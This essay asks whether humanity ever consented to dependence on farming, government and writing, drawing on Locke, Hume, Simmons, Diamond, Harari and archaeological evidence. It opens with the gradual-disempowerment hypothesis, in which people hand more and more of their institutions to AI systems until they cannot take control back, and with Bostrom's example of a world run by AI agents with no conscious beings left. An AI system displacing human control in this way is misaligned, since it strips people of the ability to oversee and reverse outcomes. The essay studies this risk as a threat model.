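# Did humanity choose agriculture, cities and literacy? What past dependencies suggest about consent to dependence on AI

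## What it would mean for a civilization to choose a dependence

Nearly everyone alive today eats food that somebody else grew, lives under a state, and relies on written records and industrial supply chains. Humanity could not easily give up any of these. Each had a beginning, and it is far from obvious that the people who lived through it chose the dependence that followed.

The question bears on a current worry about artificial intelligence (AI). Under the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence over their institutions step by step, without any attack or accident. People hand over tasks, then judgements, then much of the running of their institutions to AI systems, each time because the system does the job better or more cheaply, until they can no longer take the work back. If life under this arrangement is comfortable and hardly anyone objects, someone might deny that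 anything has gone wrong, since people got what they agreed to.

It is hard to show that humanity agreed to depend on AI, or that it ever agreed to depend on farming, cities or writing. Yet few people regard the older dependences as catastrophes. Either consent matters less here than it seems to, or the older dependences have something in their favour that dependence on AI might lack. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what a civilization's consent to a dependence would look like.

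### Using a thing and being unable to stop

A population depends on a practice or system when doing without it would cause many deaths or severely reduce welfare. Lock-in is the point after which the people who rely on the practice can no longer feasibly give it up. Neither term implies that the practice is bad, and heavy use alone is not enough for either. A commuter who drives to work every day but could take the bus uses her car without depending on it. If the bus company closes and her employer moves to the ring road, she depends on the car, though she drives no more than before.

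Individuals can be locked into a dependence that a group could give up, or the reverse. An office worker cannot drop email on her own because her colleagues would stop hearing from her, but her firm could agree to drop it. With farming, a determined individual can still live off wild food in some places, but eight billion people cannot all do so.

This matters for consent because people usually agree only to use a tool. Someone who tries it on the understanding that she can stop has not agreed to become unable to stop, and no one else may have agreed to that on her behalf. A population can drift into dependence through many separate decisions, none of which was about whether to become dependent.

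### Ord's three dystopias

An existential catastrophe is the permanent destruction of most of humanity's potential, by extinction or by an irreversible bad state. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, describes it as getting locked into a bad set of futures. The world might have no humans in it, or humans but no civilization and no way to rebuild one. Or civilization might survive in a terrible form with little or no value, which the book calls an unrecoverable dystopia. (Lock-in in the neutral sense above could also be lock-in to something good.)

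The philosopher Toby Ord sorts these dystopias by how many of the people living under them want them, and an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, illustrates his scheme. In an enforced dystopia, such as Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, some of the inhabitants want the system and impose it on the rest. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the system, but it persists because what is rational for each person is bad for all of them. The entry borrows an example from the essayist Scott Alexander, who describes a society whose citizens all hate its two rules but uphold them: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule.

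Consent enters the debate with the desired dystopia, which is one that most of its inhabitants want. Dystopia here means a future that lacks most of the value it could have had, and its inhabitants may not feel the lack. In the entry's example, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, people outsource so much to uploaded minds or AI agents that the world ends up busy and sophisticated but without any conscious beings. How many other cases count depends on one's moral theory. Anyone who thinks a good future simply is one that its inhabitants approve of will find almost none, except those like Bostrom's, where nobody exists to approve. A classical utilitarian may find many more, because the theory compares a future with the best that was attainable. According to the entry, even a world in which everyone permanently enjoyed the life of today's most privileged people might count as a dystopia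 by that standard.

A comfortable dependence on AI is a natural candidate for a desired dystopia. But an observer who only counted objections could not tell it apart from Alexander's society, where nobody openly objects either.

### Kinds of consent

"They agreed to it" can mean at least four things. Actual consent is agreement that a person gives knowing roughly what is at stake and able to refuse, as when a patient hears the risks of an operation, asks her questions and signs the form. Tacit consent is agreement that others infer from conduct, such as staying in a country or using a technology. For example, a train passenger asks whether anyone minds the window open, takes the silence as agreement, and opens it.

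Hypothetical consent is the agreement that informed people would have given if asked. A surgeon relies on it when she operates on an unconscious stranger. Retrospective endorsement is approval of a past change by people who live after it and were shaped by it. For example, a pianist may be glad that her parents made her practise when she was six, but the practice helped shape the person who now approves of it.

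A collective decision, unlike any of these, is a choice made for a group by a procedure that its members recognise. For example, when the owners of a block of flats vote to replace the boiler, those who voted against it also pay their share.

People easily confuse these senses, and the confusion matters most when time has passed. Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Center for the Governance of AI, draws two of the distinctions in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*. A process that nobody chose might by luck produce something that people would have chosen, so actual choice can differ from hypothetical choice. Approval beforehand can also differ from approval afterwards. Assadi thinks it a reasonable bet that, whatever happens, the agents living in the future will find their situation reasonable, since many arrangements work better when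 the people in them like them.

If he is right, which of Ord's classes a future falls into depends on whom we ask. A future that almost nobody wanted beforehand could become a desired dystopia once its inhabitants had grown up in it. Whether people would have consented, or later approved, is a separate question from whether such consent or approval can justify anything.

### Locke's highway and Hume's ship

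Philosophers worked out most of the theory of tacit consent while arguing about government, another thing that almost everyone lives under and hardly anyone remembers agreeing to. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke held that people are naturally free and equal, and that nobody can come under another's political power without consenting. Since few people ever expressly consent, he counted some conduct as consent. He held that anyone who possesses or enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to its laws, even by lodging there for a week, travelling on the highway, or simply being there.

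Locke's doctrine is milder than it sounds, because he thought tacit consent lasted only as long as the enjoyment that implied it. An owner who had given only tacit consent could sell his property and join another commonwealth, or found a new one in some part of the world that was "free and unpossessed". Leaving therefore required somewhere else to go. Applied to technology, the idea is that people agree to a thing by using it and withdraw their agreement by stopping. This has some appeal, and it seems a fair description up to the point of lock-in. After that, nobody has anywhere to go to live without the technology.

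David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), argued that staying in a country does not show consent to its government when a person cannot realistically leave. A poor peasant is not free to emigrate, he argued, when he speaks only his own language, knows only his own country's customs and earns barely enough to get through each day. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can escape the master's authority only by leaping into the ocean and drowning. Hume also objected that staying can express consent only if a man thinks the matter depends on his choice, and most people suppose that they owe allegiance by birth. The best case of tacit consent he could find was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its prince and laws. The people who first take up a practice, with the old way still open to them, may resemble that foreigner, but their grandchildren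 look more like the man carried aboard the ship.

The essay also contains an early description of drift. Hume granted that the first governments must have rested on a kind of consent, because no chieftain could subdue a multitude alone. But people never made a general agreement to submit. The chieftain used his authority each time to meet a particular need. Because this proved helpful, he used it more often, and people developed a habit of obeying him. Most later governments began in conquest or usurpation. Subjects obeyed at first from fear, but over time they came to regard the conqueror's family as their lawful princes. They then consented willingly, because they thought long possession had given the family a title that did not depend on their consent.

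Hume called the people's consent the best and most sacred foundation a government can have. He concluded only that it is so rare that governments must have some other foundation as well, which is not a case against government. Similarly, someone can think that humanity never agreed to farming and is still better off for having it.

### When silence counts

Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, did much to turn political philosophers against theories like Locke's, but he thinks tacit consent is real and common outside politics. In his example, a chairman ends a board meeting by announcing that the next meeting, which members must attend, will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, and asks for objections. By staying silent, the members consent to the change and are obliged to come on Tuesday.

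Their silence binds them because of what surrounds it, and Simmons lists five conditions:

1. The members know that the situation calls for their consent.
2. They have a reasonable period in which to object, and they know how to do it.
3. They know when that period ends.
4. The means of objecting are reasonable and reasonably easy.
5. Objecting would not have extremely bad consequences for them.

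A board that recognised dissent only in the form of a perfect back handspring would break the fourth condition, because dissenting would be too difficult. A chairman who required objectors to signal dissent by cutting off an arm at the elbow would break the fourth and the fifth, because dissenting would also seriously harm them. Ordinary awkwardness breaks neither condition, so a member who keeps quiet because Jones might not give him a lift to the station has still consented.

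The fifth condition is consistent with the fact that a patient who will die without an operation can validly consent to it, because she consents explicitly. When a person says nothing, observers have to infer why, and a terrible penalty for speaking explains the silence as well as agreement does. Severe consequences for refusing therefore undermine tacit consent more than spoken consent.

A technology that spreads through use will usually fail these tests even before the burden of refusing it is considered, because nobody calls people together to decide and there is no set period for objections. On Simmons's account, enthusiastic use shows something weaker, which he calls implying consent. An act may show that a person would have consented if asked, or it may bind her as if she had, as joining a baseball game may bind a player to accept the umpire's rulings, but neither is actual consent.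 Simmons suspects that Locke, in his highway example, confused enjoying a benefit with agreeing to the terms on which it comes.

Not everyone accepts so strict a standard. Edward, in *Unintentional Consent*, imagines a board member who daydreams through Jones's announcement. His colleagues could naturally tell him afterwards that he had consented by not objecting, and Edward thinks they might be right, since it was his own fault that he missed it. This could matter for AI if the public is inattentive rather than uninformed. But the example depends on a clear announcement and an invitation to object, and most of the habits that add up to a dependence come with neither. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, defends Locke by treating tacit consent as a reasonable presumption of actual consent, which contrary evidence can rebut. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*,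 drops residence and defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. Of the three, this seems the most useful for arguing that people have accepted AI, because it doesn't depend on where they live or whether they could leave. It is also the most vulnerable to Alexander's example of the electric-shock society.

These ideas about consent can settle only so much, because consent in Simmons's strict sense is something one person gives to another's actions, and it gives the other person a right. No one had the relation to early farmers that Jones has to the board. Political philosophers want to know who owes obedience to whom, whereas the question about farming or AI is whether an outcome counts as a loss. The requirement that people know what they are doing and are free to do otherwise still applies.

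### "Humanity" as the subject of a verb

Even with a perfect account of consent, "humanity chose farming" would be an odd sentence, because humanity has no procedure for choosing. Locke argued that a community that waited for everyone's consent would never act, since illness and business keep some people away from assemblies and those who attend disagree. The majority therefore has to decide, but he thought it could bind the rest only because every member had first agreed to form one community. Humanity has never had such an agreement, or an assembly. Simmons also reads the classic authors, Locke somewhat less certainly than Hobbes, as holding that majority consent binds only a community's founders, not later generations.

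Even in the celebrated cases of popular choice, few of the people affected had a say. Hume wrote that when England changed its monarch in the Revolution of 1688, a majority of seven hundred people decided for nearly ten million. In democratic Athens, women, slaves and foreigners had to obey the laws but could not vote, so fewer than a tenth of those bound by a law had ever voted on it.

The unborn make the fraction smaller still. Ord told Andy Fitch, in an interview about his book, that most of the people affected by today's government actions cannot vote, some because they are children and many more because they do not yet exist. He suggested giving ombudspersons seats in legislatures to represent future generations, while conceding that nobody can ask those generations what they think. Locke held that no father can bind his children by any compact. Each child consents separately on coming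 of age, he argued, and because people do this one at a time, nobody notices. Hume found it strange that so momentous an act should leave no trace in anyone's memory. His own explanation starts with the overlap between generations. If one generation replaced another all at once, as with silkworms or butterflies, each might set up its own government from nothing. But because people die and are born every hour, newcomers fit themselves to what they find. Children likewise learn to read long before they could have an opinion on literacy.

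Competition is another reason why nobody may be choosing. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, and he counts the rise of agriculture among the great changes that no one chose. He finds it difficult to see how humanity could avoid such a future without world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers. The first two would give humanity something like a decision procedure, while a defensive advantage would let a group refuse an innovation, fall behind its rivals and survive.

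### Five questions

It is more useful, then, to ask about particular people at particular times. Five questions cover most of what the arguments above turn on.

1. Who decided? Consent needs somebody to give it. If thousands of households each settled what to plant next season and nobody settled how their descendants would live, the outcome came by drift, however sensible each decision was.
2. What did they know? Complete foresight is too much to ask, and a patient does not need a medical degree. But people who had no idea that a way of life was at stake cannot have agreed to change it.
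3. Could they refuse? Here it helps to know what stood in the way. Hunger, a stronger neighbour and a tax collector can each make refusal ruinous, but only the neighbour and the tax collector are people whom one could accuse of coercion.
4. Could they go back? A choice that people can reverse demands less knowledge of them, because they can learn from a mistake, and as long as the exit stays open their staying tells an observer something. After lock-in it tells very little. So the order of events matters, in particular whether people understood the bargain before or after they lost the means to leave it.
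5. Whom else did it bind? An adult may take a large risk with her own life on her own say-so. Children, neighbours and later generations gave no such permission, and for the dependences of a whole civilization they far outnumber the people who were present at the start.

The answers are matters of degree, and a case can score well on some questions and badly on others. Hume's foreigner, who studies a country's laws and then moves there, easily passes the first three and may pass the fourth if he keeps his savings and his old language. His children, who are born there and speak only its language, never chose the country and would find it hard to leave.

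## Why foragers took up farming

Until about 11,500 years ago everyone was a forager, living by hunting, fishing and gathering wild foods. Then some groups in southwest Asia began to live on crops they grew. Over the next several thousand years people in China, Mexico, Peru, New Guinea and a few other regions independently did the same. Archaeologists call this change the Neolithic transition.

These first farmers are more likely to have chosen farming than anyone who has depended on it since. They still knew how to live on wild food and had plenty of land to do it on, and no farming societies existed yet to compete with them or tax them.

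### Diamond on necessity and temptation

In *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race*, Diamond (1987) disputes the long-held assumption, which he calls the progressivist view, that people took up farming because it gave more food for less work. Farmers' skeletons suggest that they were shorter and sicker than the foragers before them, and modern foragers do not seem overworked. The Hadza of Tanzania, for example, spend 14 hours a week or less getting food. Instead of asking why people chose agriculture, Diamond thinks we should ask "how we got trapped by it despite its pitfalls".

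He says the people of Dickson Mounds in Illinois, who turned to intensive maize farming around AD 1150, did so "not by choice but from necessity", because they had to feed their growing numbers. But he says that at the end of the ice ages, as populations slowly rose, bands had to choose between producing more food and limiting their growth. Some chose to produce more, unable to foresee the evils of farming and "seduced by the transient abundance" they enjoyed until their numbers caught up with the food supply. They then outbred the bands that kept foraging, and drove them off or killed them.

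These claims could all fit a single history, in which pressure on food leads to farming, farming brings a few good generations, and then population growth renews the pressure. But they have different implications for consent. People who farm from necessity cannot refuse, while those drawn in by abundance could refuse but don't know what they are getting into. The foragers whom farmers drove off did refuse, and lost their land as a result. And if farming was a mistake, as the title calls it, somebody must have been able to do otherwise.

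Bad results are also weak evidence that people had no choice. Someone who buys a house that later subsides still chose it. Poor health among farmers many generations later is good evidence that nobody chose farming knowing fully where it led, but it is much weaker evidence about what the first farmers wanted or whether they had alternatives. The claim that farming was necessary matters more for those questions, and it depends on whether populations were growing before people farmed.

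### Harari's luxury trap

The historian Yuval Noah Harari keeps the trap but relies much less on necessity. Harari (2014), in *History's Biggest Fraud*, a chapter of his book *Sapiens*, describes a "luxury trap" that closes by small steps:

1. After the last ice age, wild wheat spread through the Middle East. People carried the grain back to camp to process it and dropped some on the way, so more wheat grew along their paths and around their camps.
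2. Bands camped near the wheat for the harvest. They might have stayed four weeks at first, five weeks a generation later, then six, until the camp became a permanent village.
3. Villagers began to keep back some grain for sowing. They found that it grew better if they buried it than if they scattered it, and later they hoed, weeded, watered and manured. This left less time for hunting and gathering.
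4. Settled women could have children closer together, and they weaned them earlier, onto porridge. The children provided more hands for the fields, but they also ate the surplus, so the village had to plant more.
5. By the time life had become harder, nobody remembered living in any other way, and the village had too many people to go back.

The farmers' reasoning made sense at each step. Hoeing was hard work, but it would bring a bigger harvest, and then their children would not go to bed hungry. They did not foresee that there would be more children to feed, that villages would breed disease, that relying on a single crop would leave them exposed to drought, or that full granaries would attract thieves. Harari concludes that "nobody agreed to this deal". He is describing drift, in which people decided to hoe and to stay another week but never decided on the overall change to farming.

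His best-known line is that wheat domesticated humans, not the other way around. He writes that wheat manipulated people to its own advantage, and he names wheat, rice and potatoes as the culprits. The economist Johan Fourie, in *Why are the Danes so Individualistic?*, thinks the line captures "a fundamental truth" about the transition. But wheat has no aims, so it cannot have tricked anyone.

The image rests on the argument that a species can multiply while its members live no better. Harari estimates that the oasis of Jericho supported about a hundred fairly well-nourished foragers around 13,000 BC, and a cramped, sicklier village of a thousand by 8500 BC. He is also right that people rearranged their homes and working days around the needs of a plant. But none of this shows that they weren't choosing. A family that chooses to get a dog may also have to rearrange its days and holidays around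 the animal.

The word "fraud" is also figurative, because a fraud needs someone to commit it and the luxury trap involves only people who miscalculate. Harari credits the phrase "history's biggest fraud" to Diamond in an NPR interview, *We Went From Hunter-Gatherers To Space Explorers, But Are We Happier?*

Harari also offers an alternative to his own explanation. At Göbekli Tepe in southeast Turkey, archaeologists found monumental structures with carved stone pillars weighing up to seven tons, which he dates to about 9500 BC and attributes to foragers. Geneticists have traced einkorn, one of the first domesticated wheats, to hills about thirty kilometres away. Harari suggests that foragers may have begun to grow wheat to feed the people who built and ran a temple, and knowingly accepted a harder life for its sake. That would be much closer to a choice, because they would have understood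 at least some of the hardship and thought the purpose worth it.

### Testing the stories against the evidence

In *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, the economists Samuel Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi (2019) assemble evidence that bears on all of these accounts. Archaeologists can use the ages of the people a population buried to estimate whether it was growing. In the Levant, the eastern Mediterranean region where farming first appeared, burials suggest that the population was stationary or falling for almost eight centuries before farming began. At sites in Europe and North America, the decline before farming lasted even longer. Some of the earliest farmers also lived where wild food was abundant, as at Abu Hureyra in Syria. Farming also seems to have begun when the climate was improving, after a cold spell called the Younger Dryas ended about 11,700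 years ago.

This weakens Diamond's claim about necessity, at least as an account of how farming began. It does not rule out hunger, since food shortages can shrink a population, and Bowles and Choi acknowledge that scarcity may have played a part. But population growth does not seem to have pushed people into farming. It came afterwards, as in the fourth step of Harari's trap.

They also considered work, drawing on Bowles's earlier comparison of 15 crops, grown by methods like those of the first farmers, with the wild foods of five foraging populations. For each hour of work, including processing, the crops returned on average 63 per cent as many calories as the wild foods. The data come from recent times, so they are only indirect evidence about the first farmers. But modern foragers mostly live on land nobody else wanted, which ought to make foraging look less productive than it was.

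In the closest thing to a direct test, the botanist Jack Harlan harvested wild einkorn with a flint sickle, as foragers in Anatolia once did. He concluded that farming was not attractive enough for gatherers to adopt it on first contact, and that they must have had some compelling reason to do so.

Farming produced far more food per hectare than foraging. A single hectare of early European wheat could supply more than two-thirds of the calories that a family of five needed in a year, whereas comparable foragers used about 60 square kilometres for every five people. But with perhaps five million humans on the planet, land was plentiful and labour was scarce, so it is odd that people adopted a method that used more labour to save land.

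Some of this is compatible with Harari's account. Even if farming yielded less on average for the same work, a little of it on the best ground might have yielded more than gathering the least rewarding wild foods, and his trap requires only that each step seem worthwhile. Bowles and Choi accept the point about small amounts of farming, but they think that if small steps were enough, most groups would have farmed a little once the climate allowed, and then gradually farmed more. In fact, of the tens of thousands of separate human groups alive at the time, perhaps a dozen at most took up farming independently.

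They add that small societies tend to be at one extreme or the other. Among 870 that ethnographers described, mostly around the middle of the twentieth century, 23.1 per cent got at most 15 per cent of their food from farming and herding, and 23.0 per cent got at least 85 per cent. Only about a fifth were near the middle. But these societies had had thousands of years to specialise, so they are weaker evidence than societies from 9000 BC would be. Some early societies did mix foraging and farming. *Early to Mid-Holocene land use transitions in South Asia* (2025) describes people on the Gangetic plain and in parts of Sri Lanka who produced a little food and went on foraging. The rarity of independent origins is harder to explain away, because if small, sensible steps were enough to trap foragers in farming, far more groups should have started farming independently.

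Later states forced people to settle and sow, but Bowles and Choi doubt that anyone forced the first farmers, because nobody had the power to do so. In southwest Asia, the first state appeared about 6,000 years after the first domesticated crops, and in northern Peru the gap was nearly 8,000 years. The burials and houses at Abu Hureyra give no sign of a ruling group. The archaeologist Ofer Bar-Yosef judged that farming around Göbekli Tepe began at least five centuries before its monuments were built. If he is right, the temple cannot be why people began to farm, though it might have been a reason to farm more.

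### Ownership and the first harvests

If farming gave no more food per hour of work than foraging, and nobody imposed it, it presumably had some other advantage. Bowles and Choi propose that farming made it easier to settle who owned what, so people fought less over food.

They start from the Hawk-Dove-Bourgeois game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith devised to study contests between animals. Two players meet over a prize that one of them already has. A Hawk always fights for it. A Dove never fights, but shares the prize with another Dove and gives way to a Hawk. A Bourgeois fights if he already has the prize and yields if the other player does.

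Suppose that the prize is worth 2, that losing a fight costs 4, and that either fighter is equally likely to win. Two Hawks then get -1 each on average, because each gains 2 half the time and loses 4 the other half. If each player is also equally likely to be the one in possession, the average payoffs to the player named on the left are:

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove | Against a Bourgeois |
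|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | -1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bourgeois | -0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

In a group of Bourgeois players, whoever has the prize keeps it without a fight, so each player gets 2 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 1. A Hawk who joins the group also keeps his own prizes, but he fights for everyone else's and averages 0.5. A Dove shares what he has, gets nothing of what others have, and also averages 0.5. Since nobody does better by breaking the rule, respect for possession can last without courts or police.

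This works only if the players agree about who possesses what. Two hunters may both have wounded the same deer, and a stand of wild nuts belongs to nobody. Bowles and Choi therefore let a Bourgeois contest the other player's claim some of the time. If players contest half of all claims, then with the same numbers a Bourgeois among Bourgeois averages 0, because the fights use up all the gains, while a Dove among them averages 0.25. Players then do better if they stop fighting for their property, so the rule breaks down. It is much easier to tell who owns the barley in a plot beside somebody's house than who owns a deer. So farming can make private property workable even if it yields less food.

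Claiming property would have been hard to start among foragers, who typically shared large finds and punished those who refused. Bowles and Choi call this strategy Civic. In their version of the game, each player brings a product of his own, so two products are at stake in every meeting. Two Civics share both and get 2 each. A lone Bourgeois among Civics has to fight for his own product and gets none of theirs, so he averages -1 even when ownership is clear. With these numbers, claiming property is advantageous only once more than three-quarters of the group do it. If people contest half of all claims, that threshold rises to seven-eighths.

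About half a century ago, two men among the Batek, foragers in Malaysia, came across cultivated rice nearby and planted some in their group's territory. When it ripened, the others harvested it, and by the group's rules the two men felt obliged to share the crop with everyone, so they gave up. They could learn to grow rice on their own, but could keep the crop only if the others accepted that it was theirs. A farmer in that position is worse off than a forager, because along with the harvest he loses the seed and the work he put in months before.

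Bowles and Choi think property usually came before farming, among foragers who had already settled at unusually rich sites and had houses and stores to defend. At Huaca Prieta on the coast of Peru, for example, people lived by fishing with nets and floats, which families or individuals probably owned. Later they grew beans and avocados, and apparently extended the same rights to crops and land. A calmer climate would have let more groups settle. In a small group, a few people breaking the old rule might then have been enough to move everyone to private property.

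The model shows that farming could have begun without being more productive than foraging, not that it did. Ownership rules leave few traces, most of the evidence comes from southwest Asia, and Bowles and Choi do not claim to have found the answer. They also admit that chance would take far too long to change the rules in a village of a hundred families. They suggest that people in villages that large may have changed the rules by deliberating as equals, perhaps in the communal buildings found at several early sites. If so, some villages made a collective decision that helped lead to farming, but they were deciding who owned the stored grain, not whether to farm.

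### How long the change took

Most groups probably took up farming gradually. People gathered wild cereals, then tended them, then sowed them, and the plants changed only slowly. The ears of wild wheat and barley shatter when they ripen and scatter their seed. Domesticated ears keep their grain until someone threshes them, which makes harvesting easier but leaves the plant dependent on people to sow it. Wild ears have smooth scars where they broke, and domesticated ears have rough ones, so archaeologists can follow the change in ancient remains.

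*On the Origins and Dissemination of Domesticated Sorghum and Pearl Millet* estimates that the change in southwest Asian wheat and barley took 3,000 to 4,000 years, starting in the tenth millennium BC. *Rice Domestication Revealed by Reduced Shattering of Archaeological rice* gives at least two or three millennia for rice. Even 2,000 years is about eighty generations. These long estimates rest partly on the proportions of the two kinds of ear, which *When half is more than the whole* (2022) warns against reading too simply. On the rival view, people domesticated a whole set of crops within a few lifetimes. A grandmother could then still have described the old life to her grandchildren, which would have been impossible after eighty generations.

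Recent work also suggests that large grains are not a reliable sign of early farming, though archaeologists have often taken them as evidence that people were already selecting plants and tilling soil. SciTechDaily's *11,000-Year-Old Grains Reveal a Surprise About the Origins of Agriculture* describes a study, led by Jade Whitlam of Oxford University, of grain from two Neolithic sites in the southern Levant, el-Hemmeh and Sharara. Some of the grains were as large as domesticated ones, but the ears were still wild, the weeds were kinds that grow in little-disturbed soil, and chemical traces in the barley showed that the larger grains had simply received more water. People there were evidently using these cereals heavily well before there was anything we would recognise as a field of domesticated wheat.

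Brown (2018), in *The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering*, argues that the slowness of the change does not show that people hardly knew what they were doing. A long transition would still have consisted of steps, most of which would have taken thought. Someone who weeds a wild stand to make it thicker next year has to understand how the plant reproduces and leave some of the grain uneaten. Sowing seed in cleared ground, or breaking up the soil first, means trying something and judging the result. The tougher ears, however, may have been an unintended side effect.

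Brown infers this from what each step would require, not from direct evidence, but a recent finding about much earlier people fits it well. The Natufians were foragers who lived in the Levant about 15,000 years ago. Researchers at the University of Haifa concluded from the wear on Natufian sickle blades that these foragers harvested wild cereals over several weeks as they ripened, according to *הנאטופים בישראל פיתחו טכניקת קציר מתוחכמת לדגני בר* (2026), a report on the Israeli news site ynet. The Natufians may even have managed the next season's crop. One would not expect this of Harari's accidental farmers, though it is compatible with his point that they could not see where it led.

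There is less evidence about why people took these steps. *Altiplano agricultural origins was a process of economic resilience, not hardship* (2025) tests whether hardship drove people to farm in the Titicaca Basin, in the Andean highlands, where they took up farming between about 5,500 and 3,000 years ago. If hunger had driven them to it, their bone chemistry should show a poorer diet, with less meat, but it shows almost no change from the foragers before them. Plants already made up most of what those foragers ate, and quinoa and potatoes were the most common plant foods during the transition. This evidence comes from only one basin, and bone chemistry can't show what people hoped for. But where diets held steady, it is hard to argue that people farmed because they had no alternative.

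### Who decided, what they knew and whether they could refuse

Households and small groups seem to have made the decisions that led to farming. They decided how long to stay at a camp, how much grain to keep for sowing, and whether to respect a neighbour's claim to barley. Some villages may have agreed on rules of ownership. There is no sign that anyone considered whether their descendants should live by farming.

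Foragers knew a great deal about plants. The archaeologist Kent Flannery wrote that no human group is known to be ignorant of the connection between a plant and its seed, and the first farmers could probably judge next year's harvest well. But they could not judge life in a farming society, because there was none to study. Hume's foreigner, by contrast, could study a country's laws before he moved there.

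Foragers who later lived beside farmers could see what farming was like, which the first people to farm could not, but they had less chance to refuse it because farmers were by then taking the land. Many of these foragers may never have taken up farming. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating and limited cultural transmission* (2025) suggests that farming spread through Europe mainly because farmers had children and moved, and only to a limited extent because foragers learned it from them.

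As far as anyone can tell, the first farmers could have chosen not to farm, since they had wild food, empty land and no master. But how well each of them did depended on what the rest of the group did. A would-be farmer could not keep his crop among people who shared everything. Once property had taken hold, anyone who kept to the old rules of sharing did worse too. In the example above, a lone Civic gets 1 while the Bourgeois around him get 2. Still, a woman who set aside a basket of barley for sowing probably knew what she was doing, and she could have eaten it instead. She was deciding only what to do with the barley, and a world of farmers could come about through such decisions without anyone choosing it.

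## What farming cost and when it could no longer be given up

A family that sowed barley one spring and disliked the result could live on wild food the next. Their distant descendants no longer had that choice, though they may have had better reasons to want it. The skeletons of these later farmers give some idea of how farming affected them.

### Shorter and sicker

Diamond reports that towards the end of the ice ages, foragers in Greece and Turkey averaged 5 feet 9 inches (175 cm) for men and 5 feet 5 inches (165 cm) for women. By 3000 BC, after people there had taken up farming, the averages had fallen to 5 feet 3 inches (160 cm) for men and 5 feet (152 cm) for women. Heights recovered slowly, and when Diamond wrote, modern Greeks and Turks were still shorter than those foragers. Apart from genes, adult height depends on how well a child eats and how often she is ill, so a fall of this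 size suggests that children ate poorly or were often ill for many generations.

His other main example is Dickson Mounds, where archaeologists excavated about 800 skeletons from before and after the change to intensive maize farming. George Armelagos and his colleagues compared the farmers with the foragers who had lived there before them. They found:

- nearly 50 per cent more enamel defects, which are marks left in the teeth by malnutrition in childhood;
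- four times as much iron-deficiency anaemia, which leaves traces in the bone;
- three times as many bone lesions from infectious disease;
- more degeneration of the spine, probably from hard labour.

Armelagos put life expectancy at birth at about 26 years before the change and 19 after it.

Diamond blames a diet of one or a few starchy crops, along with the failed harvests and village diseases that Harari also describes. He adds that some people escaped the worst of it. Skeletons from royal tombs at Mycenae in Greece, from about 1500 BC, are two or three inches taller than those of commoners and have on average one bad or missing tooth instead of six.

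### How much of this holds up

*Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reports that later studies have largely confirmed, with a few exceptions, that people became shorter around the time of the transition to farming. How much of this decline was due to farming is less clear. Stock and Wells (2023), in *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans*, report that in many regions bodies shrank before anyone farmed. Body size then stayed fairly stable for thousands of years where people domesticated local species and kept foraging for a long time.

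In the central Mediterranean, for example, people were getting shorter before farming arrived. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues, 2023) estimates the heights of 361 people who lived there over the last 30,000 years. Average height declined slowly through the last part of the ice age and began to fall faster about 9,000 years ago. The first farmers arrived only about 8,100 years ago, so something else must have started the decline. But height kept falling for another 1,600 years after they arrived, and women recovered later than men. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examines 407 adult skeletons from central and southeast Europe and finds stunted growth after the transition, followed by a gradual recovery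 over 6,000 years.

Some of the fall in height may also come from comparing different peoples. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* used ancient DNA to predict people's height from their genes alone. Predicted height was high among European foragers and dropped sharply when farming arrived. If shorter farmers moved in and replaced taller foragers, average height would have fallen even if every child had eaten well.

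Wells and Stock (2020), in *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, also reinterpret the small bodies of early farmers. They start from the idea that a body has limited energy to divide between maintaining itself, growing, reproducing and fighting disease. Farming supplied more energy overall, but settled life brought more infections and allowed women to have children closer together. Wells and Stock propose that farmers' bodies therefore put more energy into immunity and reproduction and less into growth. This would explain why populations grew while the signs of health got worse. It wouldn't make the change harmless, because a girl who grew less while fighting infections still spent her childhood ill, and having more children benefited her only if she wanted them.

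### The osteological paradox

McFadden, Anderson and colleagues (2026) say in *From Optimism to Opportunity* that healthier populations can leave sicker-looking skeletons, because lesions take time to form and only people who survive for a while develop them. Suppose two children catch the same disease. The girl dies within a week, before it can mark her bones, and the boy survives for ten years with lesions on his. An archaeologist who digs them up may conclude that the boy was sicklier. James Wood and his colleagues described this problem, called the osteological paradox, in 1992. A cemetery is also a biased sample of the living. It contains only the ten-year-olds who died at ten, and they were probably frailer than the others in their village.

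If this is what happened at Dickson Mounds, the extra lesions might mean that more sick people were surviving. Researchers can test this by checking whether people with a given mark died younger than people without it. McFadden and colleagues describe a study of Ancestral Puebloans, in the American Southwest, which found that people with enamel defects had a higher risk of death, and they say that much earlier research agrees. At Dickson Mounds itself, enamel defects were associated with a life expectancy nearly ten years shorter, which makes it harder to treat them as a sign of toughness. With other lesions, it matters whether they had healed. In medieval London, people with healed lesions on the surface of their bones tended to outlive their peers, while people with active ones died sooner.

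The life expectancy figures have a separate weakness. Archaeologists often estimate life expectancy from the ages of the dead by assuming that the population was neither growing nor shrinking. Meindl, Mensforth and York point out in *Overcoming Biases in the Paleodemographic Record* that if the population was growing, this method underestimates life expectancy, sometimes greatly.

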